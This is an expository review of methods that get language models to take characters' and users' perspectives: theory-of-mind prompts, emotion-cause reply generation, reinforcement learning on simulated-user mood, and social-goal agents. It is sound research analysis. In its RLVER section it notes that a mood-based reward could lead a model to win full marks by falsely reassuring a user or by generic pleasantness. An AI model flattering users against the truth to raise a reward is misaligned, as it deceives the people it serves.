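Models also make mistakes when they filter. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) checked GPT-3.5-Turbo's lists for 50 false-belief questions. The model kept events the character didn't know about for 18% of the questions, and removed events the character did know about for 30%. In one story, a radish is in a crate when Liam leaves, and Owen then moves it to a bottle. The model removed both the move and the fact that the radish had been in the crate, keeping only that Liam had entered and left the yard. It then answered "bottle" instead of "crate".

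Jeon and Lee's method, also called PICTURE, has the model work from the whole story. It asks the model what the character does and does not know, then has it think step by step. For Hanna, the model would first write something like "Hanna does not know that Joel moved the phone" and then answer. With PICTURE, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 86% on false beliefs in BigToM, compared with 70% with SimToM, and 58% in FANToM's conversations, compared with 27%. Jeon and Lee attribute the gains to stating explicitly what the character does not know. That seems right for BigToM, where adding step-by-step reasoning to SimToM raised its score only to 74%. On FANToM the same addition raised SimToM's score to 53%, so most of the gain there probably came from letting the model reason before it answered.

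#### Why filtering does not help with "Great"

Hanna heard what Joel told her and knows what she replied. The filtered story therefore contains the same evidence about her feelings as the full one, and filtering can only make the model's answer worse, by dropping something she knew. Jeon and Lee's results with GPT-3.5-Turbo on parts of ToMBench fit this. On desires, SimToM scored 58.6%, compared with 61.1% for answering directly. On non-literal speech, it scored 69.6%, compared with 71.5%. On intentions, it was less than a percentage point better.

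Real conversations also have the opposite problem, because the text often leaves out what matters about the other person. Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions about real blog posts, including one about why a love interest had not returned a message. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote, in that person's voice, that schoolwork might have taken priority. This was right, though its only basis was a passing mention of studying. For another question, the model built a detailed perspective on a premise that appeared nowhere in the text. A reader can check a filtered list against the story line by line, but some claims in an imagined perspective can't be checked against the text.

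Filtering has also become less useful as models have improved. In a 2026 comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 99% on BigToM with either SimToM or step-by-step reasoning, and SimToM lowered the score of Google's Gemma-4 by five points. SimToM still helped on FANToM, where people come and go during a conversation. Saxena and colleagues compared prompts for three small open models on four tests. SimToM was the best prompt in only one of the twelve model-test combinations, raising Qwen2.5-7B from 40.5% to 45.6% on OpenToM. Prompts that reminded the model of the character's mental state did better on SimpleToM.

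### Perspectives inside perspectives

Suppose the story has a fifth event in which Hanna comes back for her coat and sees Joel move the phone, but he does not notice her. She will now look in the cupboard, but Joel thinks she will look in the drawer.

SimToM handles only part of this second-order question. It would list what Joel knows, events 1 to 4, and leave the model to work out Hanna's belief from that list. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called RecToM that repeats the procedure for each person in the question.

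RecToM first has the model translate each event into facts that it adds or removes. A program then updates the state of the world after each event *t*:

*s*ₜ = (*s*ₜ₋₁ \ Δₜ⁻) ∪ Δₜ⁺

The new state is the old state minus the removed facts (Δ⁻) plus the added facts (Δ⁺). Event 4 removes "phone in drawer" and adds "phone in cupboard". The model then builds Joel's perspective by keeping what he could observe and carrying forward his previous beliefs about whatever he could not see. It leaves out event 5 because Joel never noticed Hanna.

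The model then builds Hanna's perspective from Joel's version of events. In that version she leaves at event 3 and sees nothing afterwards, so in her perspective the phone stays in the drawer. The nested question is now just "Where is the phone?", and the answer is its final location, the drawer. The order matters because starting with Hanna's perspective and building Joel's inside it would give "cupboard", which is where Hanna thinks Joel thinks the phone is.

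Lei and colleagues tested this on 400 HiToM questions, from plain facts up to fourth-order beliefs.

| Model | Step by step | SimToM | RecToM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.8% | 89.8% | 100% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.3% | 91.3% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.5% | 90.8% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 76.0% | 83.8% | 99.5% |

These scores are excellent, but the method relies heavily on rules in the task description about who can see what. In HiToM, for example, everyone notices when somebody enters or leaves a room, but only people in the room see an object move. The model has to translate sentences and apply the rules, while the program does some of the bookkeeping. RecToM also assumes that nobody holds contradictory beliefs, which is more reasonable for characters in a puzzle than for real people.

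An ablation by Lei and colleagues suggests that writing down where everything stands after each event accounts for more of the advantage over SimToM than the recursion does. When they removed the written states and kept only lists of the events each person had observed, GPT-5.4 fell to 93% on HiToM and Gemma-4 to 88%. When the model did the program's updates itself, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. With the written states, GPT-5.4 used about 6,600 tokens per HiToM question, compared with 600 for step-by-step reasoning.

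Conversations are harder because it is less clear who heard what. RecToM's scores on FANToM ranged from 86% to 98%. Some errors came from treating a person who joined near the end of a discussion as having heard all of it.

### When nobody has missed anything

In an early method for dialogue, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2023) told the model to explain each utterance and then use those explanations to answer (*Self-Explanation Prompting Improves Dialogue Understanding in Large Language Models*). The method does not try to separate what each speaker knows. In the example of Hanna and Joel, the model might write that Joel is informing Hanna of an assignment and that Hanna is accepting it, and then say how she feels.

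This raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 35.9% to 44.4% on MultiWOZ, where the model has to record everything a customer has asked for when booking travel and restaurants. An instruction to "first understand the dialogue" gave only 36.5%, and asking for a summary gave 41.0%, so the detail of the explanations seems to matter. The explanations typically fixed concrete mistakes, such as recording 12:45 as a taxi's departure time when the customer needed to arrive by then.

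The benefit was much smaller for recognizing emotions. On MELD, a dataset of lines from the television series *Friends* with emotion labels, self-explanation raised the score from 59.1% to 61.7%, but plain step-by-step reasoning reached 61.5%. Gao and colleagues suggest that their explanations focus on what the words mean, which may reveal little about feeling. For example, an explanation that Hanna "accepts the assignment" doesn't show whether she is pleased.

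*Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2026) presents Shoes-of-Others prefilling, a method meant to work for feelings, desires and intentions as well as beliefs. It fixes the first sentence of the model's output. For the question about the demo, the model receives the story, the question and four options, and its output begins, "Let's put ourselves in Hanna's shoes." A small program takes the name from the question. The model might then write that Hanna has had very little notice, so "Great" is probably sarcastic, and choose "annoyed". The method doesn't hide any of the story from the model, so it doesn't depend on anyone having missed an event.

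The table gives average accuracy on first-order questions across beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. The first number in each cell is for ToMATO and the second for ToMBench.

| Procedure | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 54.9, 49.2 | 81.4, 66.0 |
| Shoes sentence at the end of the prompt | 51.6, 46.0 | 82.7, 67.6 |
| Output begins "Let's think step-by-step" | 64.0, 54.6 | 80.0, 61.3 |
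| Output begins with the shoes sentence | 67.5, 59.2 | 83.1, 68.0 |

Llama-3-8B gained 12.6 points on ToMATO with the sentence about being in someone else's shoes, but it also gained 9.1 points when starting with "Let's think step-by-step" instead. Only the 3.5-point difference is evidence for perspective-taking in particular. On ToMBench, the difference is 4.6 of 10 points. On second-order false beliefs, Llama-3-8B did no better with the shoes sentence than with the step-by-step one. The larger model gained only about two points on each test with the shoes sentence, although the step-by-step opening lowered its scores.

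Putting the same sentence in the prompt often did not help. It lowered scores for Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and raised them by one or two points for Llama-3-70B and Mistral 7B. Both versions include the idea of taking someone's perspective, so the position of the sentence must matter. One plausible reason is that the instructions required a strict answer format, a letter in square brackets, and a model might give that answer immediately unless the start of its output already commits it to reasoning.

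Shinoda and colleagues also removed the character's name. Accuracy on ToMATO fell from 62.8% to 29.4% when the output began "Let's put ourselves in others' shoes", and they conclude that the name is probably necessary to guide the reasoning. However, "Let's put ourselves in shoes of others", which means the same thing, scored 16.2%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a score this low suggests that many outputs contained no answer in the required format. If so, the ablation provides little evidence of how much the name helps a model understand the character.

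All of these models are old. OpenAI's models did not allow prefilling, so the method's best result is on a Llama model from 2024. Current reasoning models already write a long chain of thought, so the sentence may add little for them, but somebody would have to test this.

### What a higher score shows

A perspective prompt can raise a model's score in at least three ways. It might enable the model to make an inference that it could not make before. It might direct the model's attention to the facts relevant to an inference it could already make. Or it might lead the model to produce more answers in a form that the scoring program accepts.

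Answer format is the easiest of these to test. Researchers can count the outputs that contain no readable answer and report accuracy on the rest. They can also avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, as Saxena and colleagues did. GPT-4o mini's score on ToMATO fell from 78% to 51% when it was asked to think step by step. It seems unlikely that this request made the model so much worse at understanding people, but a result like this is hard to interpret without one of these checks.

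Comparisons between prompts should also hold the amount of reasoning constant. Reasoning with Shoes-of-Others averaged 173 tokens on ToMATO, compared with 168 for the step-by-step opening, and was the shorter of the two on ToMBench. Length therefore does not explain the advantage of Shoes-of-Others over that opening.

Researchers can vary what the instruction asks for to separate the effect of attention from that of new inference. Jeon and Lee did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo on ToMi's false-belief questions, keeping "Think step by step" in every version of the prompt.

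| Instruction | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Six ways of asking what the character does and does not know | 82.3–83.5% |
| "Completely ignore what {character} thinks." | 76.7% |
| "Output the incorrect answer for {character}'s perspective." | 69.5% |
| "It's a beautiful day." | 57.8% |

They conclude that the instruction has to encourage reasoning about what the character knows. But in the second row, an instruction to ignore the character's thoughts produced about three quarters of the benefit of an instruction to consider them. A model that had ignored those thoughts would have named the object's true location and got almost every false-belief question wrong. Merely mentioning the character's point of view seems to have been enough to prompt an inference the model could already make.

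A prompt can also make a model more likely to answer that someone is mistaken, as extra reasoning seems to have done with o3-mini. In Jeon and Lee's results on BigToM, SimToM raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 70% but lowered it on true beliefs from 60% to 44%. Much of the apparent improvement may have come from a change in which answer the model tended to give. PICTURE raised both scores, which is better evidence that the model was tracking what the character knew.

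Another useful control would be to have the model write from Joel's perspective and then answer the question about Hanna. If it did as well as when it wrote from Hanna's, the content of the perspective would not explain the improvement. Altered stories, such as the one with the transparent popcorn bag, would be a further test.

Current models still respond to this kind of prompt when they give practical help. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 390 scenarios in which a user's request rests on a mistaken belief. In one, a user sees an error message about a missing software package and asks for it to be reinstalled, but the package is there and the program is running in the wrong environment. A model judge scored the solutions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 13 points higher on average when the prompt told it to infer the user's beliefs and background first and to use them. But the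 user is wrong in every scenario, so a prompt that just made the model more suspicious of requests would score well too. Adding users who have diagnosed their problem correctly would show whether the model understands the user better or is just more suspicious.

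## Working out a speaker's emotion and its cause before replying

Suppose Hanna tells a chatbot, "My team dropped my plan on Monday and I feel awful." The reply "You sound upset" names her feeling correctly but adds nothing to what she said. She may feel awful because she lost six weeks of work, because she heard the news from someone outside the team, or because she now fears for her job. If she is upset about the lost work, she may want someone to acknowledge it, but praise for the plan won't address a fear of losing her job.

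A system that answers Hanna can recognise her emotion, sound empathetic, and be right about why she in particular feels this way and what she wants. Researchers often don't distinguish between these three kinds of success. "You must be so disappointed after all that work" sounds empathetic even if the work isn't what bothers her.

### Finding the words that express the cause

*Perspective-taking and Pragmatics for Generating Empathetic Responses Focused on Emotion Causes* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2021) was an early attempt to generate replies more specific than generic sympathy. Its method finds the words in a message that express the cause of the speaker's emotion, then steers the reply towards those words.

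Kim and colleagues used EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of about 25,000 conversations. Each contributor received one of 32 emotion labels, such as "grateful", and described a related experience of their own. Nobody had marked which words expressed the cause of the emotion, so Kim and colleagues trained a language model to take a label and write a situation that could go with it. Given "angry", for example, it wrote about a cousin who had stolen a daughter's things. They regard this as a form of perspective-taking, because the model simulates what someone with that emotion might say.

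To recognise the emotion in a new message *c*, the method applies Bayes' rule:

*P*(*E* | *c*) ∝ *P*(*c* | *E*) × *P*(*E*)

*P*(*c* | *E*) is the probability that the model would write this message if the emotion were *E*. *P*(*E*) is how common the emotion is, and the method assumes that all 32 emotions are equally common. It therefore picks the emotion *ê* that makes the message most probable.

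It then scores each word *w* by how strongly it points to *ê*:

*P*(*ê* | *w*) ≈ *P*(*w* | *ê*, *v*) × *P*(*ê*) / Σ *P*(*w* | *e*′, *v*) × *P*(*e*′)

Here *v* is the words before *w*. The sum runs over three emotions *e*′, which are *ê* and the two that fit the message worst. Suppose that after "My team", the word "dropped" has a probability of 0.03 if the writer is disappointed, 0.01 if she is joyful, and 0.01 if she is grateful. The score of "dropped" is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.6. If "Monday" is equally likely under all three emotions, it scores 0.33. The five words with the highest scores count as the cause.

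These scores measure association, which is only a rough guide to cause. When someone wrote angrily that "dumb criminals" had shot their neighbours, the five words included "shot" and "neighbors", but also "dumb" and "moved".

### Making the reply show which cause it is about

The second half of the method uses the Rational Speech Acts framework, in which a speaker chooses words by considering what a listener would conclude from them. Here the speaker is a dialogue model, and the listener is a calculation that estimates which message the reply is answering.

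The calculation starts from an ordinary dialogue model, *S*₀. It gives the probability *S*₀(*u* | *c*, *r*) that the next word is *u*, given the message *c* and the reply so far, *r*. The listener, *L*₀, compares the real message with some altered ones:

*L*₀(*c* | *r*, *u*) = *S*₀(*u* | *c*, *r*)ᵝ × *p*(*c*) / Σ *S*₀(*u* | *c*′, *r*)ᵝ × *p*(*c*′)

*p*(*c*) is the listener's belief in the real message before seeing the new word, and the listener updates it after each word. The sum runs over every message *c*′ in the comparison, including the real one. β sets how heavily the dialogue model's probabilities count. The final speaker, *S*₁, combines the two:

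*S*₁(*u* | *c*, *r*) ∝ *L*₀(*c* | *r*, *u*)ᵅ × *S*₀(*u* | *c*, *r*)

A higher α puts more weight on helping the listener guess correctly.

Earlier systems compared the real message with unrelated ones. Kim and colleagues instead replaced only the cause words, turning "I was sick from the flu" into something like "I was laughing from the relief". A reply can then help the listener tell the real message from the altered one only by reflecting the words that differ.

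Suppose Hanna's message is "My team dropped my plan on Monday" and the altered one is "My team praised my plan on Monday". To keep the arithmetic short, the model chooses between two whole replies instead of building one word by word. The listener initially assigns equal probability to the two messages, β is 1, and α is 2.

| | "How was the rest of your week?" | "Did they say why?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
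| *S*₀, given the real message | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| *S*₀, given the altered message | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| *L*₀, belief in the real message | 0.60 / 1.50 = 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |
| *L*₀² × *S*₀ | 0.096 | 0.256 |
| *S*₁, after rescaling to 100% | 27% | 73% |

The ordinary model ranks the question about her week above the one about the decision. The adjusted model ranks them the other way around, because asking about the decision would be odd if the team had praised her plan.

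Hanna herself plays no part in this calculation. If the method had picked "Monday" as the cause, the altered message would have named another day, and the same formulas would have pushed the model to talk about Monday.

### How well the cause-word method worked

To test the first half, Kim and colleagues asked three crowd workers to mark the cause words in each situation and kept only the words that all three chose. The table gives the percentage of those words that each method found with one, three or five guesses.

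| | One guess | Three guesses | Five guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person | 41.3% | 81.1% | 95.0% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 17.3% | 48.1% | 68.4% |
| Attention weights of an emotion classifier | 13.8% | 40.6% | 61.2% |
| Random words | 10.7% | 30.6% | 48.5% |

Each situation had 2.3 cause words on average, so even a perfect first guess would find somewhat less than half of them. The human judge came close to that limit, but this result comes from one person judging 100 examples, and it measures agreement with other readers. Kim and colleagues note in a footnote that only the person who supplied the emotion label could mark its true cause. The method beat the alternatives, but with five guesses it was only 20 points better than picking words at random.

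They used separate models to score the replies from 0 to 2 on two expressions of empathy. Exploration is showing interest in the other person's situation, and interpretation is expressing an understanding of it. These are the results for Blender, a dialogue model from Facebook.

| Version of Blender | Cause words per reply | Exploration | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
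| Told the predicted emotion | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Rational Speech Acts, unrelated messages | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Rational Speech Acts, altered cause words | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Telling Blender the emotion made little difference, which supports the view that naming a feeling is not enough. Almost all of the gain in exploration came from the Rational Speech Acts step and did not depend on the cause words, although the gain in interpretation did.

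Raters also judged the adjusted replies more empathetic more often than the ordinary replies from three dialogue models. They favored the adjusted reply 47% of the time and the ordinary one 20% of the time for MIME, 42% and 29% for DodecaTransformer, and 45% and 37% for Blender. The rest were ties. On a four-point scale, Blender's empathy rating rose only from 2.91 to 3.00. The raters agreed with one another only modestly (0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and none of them had written the message being answered.

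A reply can draw on the words a method picks out as the cause of an emotion and still miss the actual cause. In one published example, a speaker was proud of having finished a marathon whose route crossed the Grand Canal on a bridge of boats. The method picked out "Canal", among other words, and the reply was "Wow, that sounds amazing! I've never been to Europe, but I've heard of it." This is more specific than the ordinary model's reply, which was roughly "that sounds like a lot of fun", but it has nothing to do with why the runner was proud.

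### Stating the emotion, cause and need first

*Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo et al., 2026) reviews 146 studies of emotional-support systems and describes a shift from specialised models like this one to general-purpose language models. These can write fluent, specific replies without a separate component to estimate the cause of an emotion, so developers now more often ask the model to reason about the person in words before replying.

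For Hanna's message, such a model might write, "Emotion: disappointment. Cause: the team rejected work she cared about. Need: acknowledgement." A reader can check this explanation line by line, unlike a list of five words. Her message supports the emotion fairly well, the cause less well, and the need hardly at all.

Researchers have tried several ways of having a model reason about a speaker's emotion before it replies. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, describe Chain of Empathy, a 2023 method that adds steps in which the model analyses the emotional content and considers principles from therapy. Other methods ask the model for the person's appraisal, which is their own judgement of what an event means for them, such as whether it blocks something they wanted. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective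 language model game agents* had GPT-3.5 appraise a situation before naming the likely emotion, and found that its performance depended on the prompting strategy. Developers can also train a model on worked examples of this reasoning. *EmoLLM* (2026) uses one such method, ESCoT, as a baseline. ESCoT has the model work through the emotion, the appraisal and a plan for supporting the person before it replies.

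Working out the emotion and its cause before replying makes sense, since it's hard to fit a reply to a cause without some idea of what the cause is. But doing so first doesn't make the stated cause more likely to be true, and a confident wrong guess could do more harm than a vague reply. Gao and colleagues' results on *Friends* dialogue are another reason for caution, because explaining each line improved a model's emotion labels barely more than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did.

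### Training on a simulated user's mood

Reinforcement learning, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. The model produces many replies, each conversation gets a score, and training makes the kinds of replies that scored well more likely. This takes thousands of scored conversations, which would be expensive to collect from people, so researchers have used language models to play the user.

#### How the simulated user works

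Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, built such a user at the Chinese company Tencent. Their framework, SAGE, gives a language model a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention that it must not reveal. There are eight hidden intentions, among them wanting someone to listen, wanting practical advice and wanting praise for something specific. The user also has a mood score from 0 to 100, which changes after every reply:

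(*e*ₜ, *h*ₜ) = *f*(*S*, *c*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ₋₁)

*e*ₜ is the mood after turn *t*, and *h*ₜ is a written account of the user's inner thoughts. *S* is the simulated user, *c*ₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far and *e*ₜ₋₁ is the previous mood. The function *f* is a prompt that instructs the language model to consider what the reply meant, whether it fits the hidden intention and how this character would react, and then to choose a mood change between −10 and +10. A second prompt uses the new mood to generate the user's next message.

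Zhang and colleagues ran 100 such conversations with each of 18 models. Average final mood scores ranged from 19.1 for Qwen2.5-72B to 79.9 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

The mood score reportedly correlates strongly (0.82) with an established questionnaire about relationships in counselling. But DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire by reading the simulated user's inner thoughts, which, by default, it had also written, so the correlation mostly shows that the simulation is consistent with itself. Better evidence comes from four people who read 100 moments in these conversations and judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall. On average, they agreed with the simulator 85% of the time and with one another 79% of the time. The simulated reactions therefore seem plausible to outsiders, at least in their direction.

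#### What the reward taught

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, turned this test into a training method. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, talked to simulated users in 500 scenarios. The reward for a conversation was

*r* = *e*ₜ / 100

where *e*ₜ is now the mood at the end, so a user who finishes at 80 gives a reward of 0.8. They compared two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, with and without a requirement to write down some thoughts before each reply.

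| Model | Average final mood | Ended at 100 | Ended below 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO, no written thoughts | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO, written thoughts | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO, no written thoughts | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
| GRPO, written thoughts | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |

This is a large improvement for a small model, with little loss elsewhere. The best version's score on a mathematics test fell from 77.8 to 76.6. Writing thoughts first helped a lot with PPO and a little with GRPO. However, the model is prompted to think about its reply strategy and how to improve a friend's mood, but not about what the friend feels or why, so its thoughts need not explain the friend's perspective.

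Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because a fixed procedure produces it and gives written reasons. The term has a weaker meaning here than in mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one, since a mood score is another model's estimate of how a fictional person would react.

The best model's score dropped from 79.2 to 59.6 when it was tested with a more demanding simulated user. The original user could respond well to general encouragement even if the reply missed its hidden intention. The demanding one revealed less and responded well only to replies that addressed that intention, so some of the model's earlier success probably came from being pleasant in general. Training with the demanding user did not fix this. The resulting model scored only 44.7 with that same user, perhaps because a weak model rarely got a good response and so had little success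 to learn from.

The reward can also conflict with honesty. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user's hidden intention was to hear that they had done nothing wrong. If Joel were that user, a model could earn full marks by assuring him that he had treated Hanna well, even if he hadn't. In 132 other scenarios, the reward favors the opposite approach, because the user wants help reflecting on their own part or a critical analysis of what went wrong.

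#### Later versions

In *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept the reward but changed which conversations the model trains on. They varied how readily the simulated user opens up, how upset the user is and how much the user trusts the model, which gives 24 combinations. Training favours the combinations in which the model succeeds about half the time, since those give it both successes and failures to learn from. They compared this method with RLVER, starting from Qwen3-8B and using the same data and amount of training.

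| | Final mood (SAGE) | Human rating, 0 to 4 | EIBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 53.9 | 2.3 | −22.4 |
| RLVER | 72.0 | 3.0 | −9.8 |
| New method | 79.2 | 3.5 | −7.6 |

The human ratings matter most. Three people scored the conversations without knowing which system had produced them, and their agreement was good (0.78). But the conversations were with simulated users, and the rating combined empathy with relevance, helpfulness and coherence.

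*EIBench* (2026) aims to reward generic sympathy less. Its simulated user reports changes in anger and trust after each reply. These can change by one or two points after a generic acknowledgement, three to five after a reply that concretely addresses the person's concern, and six to eight after one that shifts the person's stance. The new method's advantage over RLVER looks modest on this test.

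In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a 23-year-old illustrator complains that her partner calls her work a cute hobby. Her hidden need is for someone to recognise her as an artist. The RLVER model replied that she was right and that her partner had ignored her by choice, and her mood fell from 40 to 10. The new model's reply was about the labour and identity she had put into the work, and her mood rose to 98. The RLVER model had clearly recognised that she was angry, and taking her side is a common way to sound empathetic, but its reply failed because it was wrong about what she needed. Wei and colleagues chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

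Researchers also disagree about whether a single score can measure the quality of support. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) separates the simulated person seeking help from a "rewarder" that scores each turn. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" because no reply is uniquely correct. It adds that someone may want reassurance first, then understanding, and only later advice. SAGE's users have one hidden intention for the whole conversation, so a model trained on them gets little practice at noticing when these needs change.

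### Emotional-intelligence tests

Psychologists have tests of emotional understanding with answer keys that weren't written by a language model. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five of these tests to six models, including GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

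| What the test asks | Models | People | Source of the answer key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a person most likely feels (STEU) | 78% | 60% | Appraisal theory |
| Which two emotions a description conveys (GEMOK-Blends) | 85% | 67% | Research on the signs of each emotion |
| What would most help someone in a bad situation (STEM) | 78% | 52% | Experts |
| How to think about a setback of one's own at work (GECo Regulation) | 86% | 56% | Research on coping |
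| How to handle a colleague's emotion (GECo Management) | 75% | 45% | Theory of conflict management |

Human scores depend on who takes the test. In a later part of the study, online participants scored 54% on the last test, compared with 45% earlier. Even so, the models' lead is large, and every model beat the human average on every test. The models tended to do better on questions that people found easier, which suggests they may have used the text in a similar way. GPT-4 could also write new versions of the tests, which overall were about as difficult for people as the originals.

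In one question, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the model must choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Relief is the natural choice. The question tests useful knowledge of how people usually react, which the models clearly have. But it supplies the one fact that matters and the possible feelings, and leaves out everything else about Alfonso. A real Alfonso might regret that his supervisor left before he could file a complaint. A good listener would find this out by asking, which a multiple-choice test doesn't reward.

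Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations are more ambiguous than the tests and depend on what someone said earlier, and that the tests come from Western countries. The tests' answer keys also count some responses as correct because a theory recommends them. A model can choose the recommended way to comfort a crying colleague even if that colleague doesn't want it.

A model can achieve some of the three kinds of success without the others. o1 and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average on these tests, at 84% each. On SAGE, what appear to be the same versions left simulated users with average moods of only 29.0 and 37.6, and placed 17th and 12th of the 18 models. They knew what people usually feel and how best to respond, but by SAGE's measure they did poorly in conversation. RLVER shows that training can greatly improve a model's effect on a simulated user. A model might improve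 in this way without learning anything new about emotions.

Neither kind of score measures how often a model is right about a real person. Among these studies, a small result in Kim and colleagues' appendix comes closest, because the contributors to EmpatheticDialogues described their own experiences to match a given emotion. Given only the description, Kim and colleagues' method picked the right label out of 32 about 40% of the time, and an ordinary classifier did so 55% of the time. Some of the labels are similar, such as "angry" and "furious", so many of the errors may be minor. The label covers only the emotion, so checking the cause and the need would mean asking the contributors what had made them feel that way and what they had hoped to hear.

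## Stating the other speaker's beliefs and goals before replying

In a conversation, Joel may want Hanna to help with his launch, while Hanna wants the launch to follow the timeline she drafted. He is more likely to get her help if he works out what she wants and how she will take his next message. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, had language models write down guesses like these before each reply, then trained the models on the guesses that had led to successful conversations. The trained system, ToMAgent, gets better results than the same models do without the guesses. The training includes no check on whether the guesses are true.

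### Sotopia and its scores

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *SOTOPIA*, the role-playing environment that Hwang and colleagues used for their tests. It has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, and each player gets a goal that the other cannot see. In one scenario, a man is asking $100 for an antique chair. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90. They take turns speaking, gesturing or acting, for up to 20 turns.

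A model judge then reads the conversation and scores each player on seven scales, three of which Hwang and colleagues used. The goal score, from 0 to 10, measures how fully the player achieved the private goal. The relationship score, from −5 to 5, is negative if the conversation damaged the characters' relationship. The knowledge score, from 0 to 10, measures whether the player learned anything new and important.

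Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with people's. When models played the characters, the correlation was 0.71 for goals, 0.56 for relationships and only 0.33 for knowledge. When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it more often scored too high. Zhou and colleagues also identified a set of hard scenarios, on which people averaged about 6 for goals and GPT-4 averaged 4.85. Hwang and colleagues used 14 hard scenarios with five pairs of characters each, for a total of 70 conversations.

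### How ToMAgent learns

Hwang and colleagues made the training examples in six steps.

1. Take a scenario and the opening of a conversation, at most four turns long.
2. Have the model write two hypotheses about the speakers' mental states. Each is a short paragraph about what its own character and the partner believe, want, intend, feel or know.
3. Have it draft two replies for each hypothesis, which makes four candidates.
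4. Continue the conversation from each candidate for up to four more turns, with another model, Qwen2.5-14B, as the partner.
5. Have a version of Google's Gemini Flash score how well each character achieved their goal, and average the two scores.
6. Keep every candidate that averages at least 9 out of 10, or the best one if none does.

They then fine-tuned the model to write the kept hypothesis from the conversation so far, and to write the kept reply from the conversation and the hypothesis. When the trained model talks to someone, it writes a hypothesis first and then a reply. Its prompt includes its own character's goal but not the partner's.

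Suppose the model is playing Joel and the simulated Hanna's goal is to have the launch follow her timeline. The scores here are invented.

| Hypothesis about Hanna | Joel's reply | Joel's goal | Hanna's goal | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She resents the decision | "I'd like to use your timeline. Could you help me fit it in?" | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |
| She resents the decision | "I'm so sorry. I feel terrible about this." | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
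| She doesn't mind and is in a hurry | "Thanks. Can we use your timeline? Details tomorrow." | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| She doesn't mind and is in a hurry | "Thanks! I'll send you your tasks." | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |

The first and third candidates would both go into the training set, although at least one of their contradictory hypotheses must be false. Both replies happen to offer Hanna what she wants, and the method credits each hypothesis for the reply that followed it. The average doesn't measure how likely either hypothesis is, whereas some other methods weight hypotheses by their probability.

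### What the prompt adds and what the training adds

A model can also write hypotheses without special training. Hwang and colleagues tested this by using a two-step prompt to have the model write the mental states first and then a reply based on them. They also trained versions on only the replies or only the mental states. Each cell of the table gives the goal score on the hard set, followed by the relationship score.

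| Procedure | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply directly | 4.96, 0.18 | 5.26, 0.58 | 4.22, −1.59 | 6.24, 0.77 |
| Two-step prompt, no training | 5.27, 1.04 | 5.86, 2.17 | 4.80, −0.52 | 6.67, 1.51 |
| Trained on replies only | 5.23, 1.22 | 5.70, 1.36 | 4.85, −0.35 | not tested |
| Trained on mental states only | 5.42, 1.70 | 6.30, 2.40 | 5.06, 0.33 | not tested |
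| Trained on both (ToMAgent) | 5.88, 1.90 | 6.32, 2.33 | 5.68, 1.27 | not tested |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the prompt alone accounts for more than half of the improvement in the goal score and nearly all of the improvement in the relationship score. Training matters more for the other two models, especially Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B benefited from the prompt mainly in difficult conversations. Over all 90 scenarios, the prompt raised its goal score only from 7.26 to 7.30, while training raised it to 7.67. By contrast, the prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's goal score more over all the scenarios than on the hard set, and raised Llama-3.1-8B's by about the same amount on both.

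Most of the models that wrote mental states also had better relationship scores than the same models trained only on replies. The two exceptions in the table, the prompted versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored slightly lower. Training on replies alone improved the goal score, but it did less to prevent damage to the characters' relationships.

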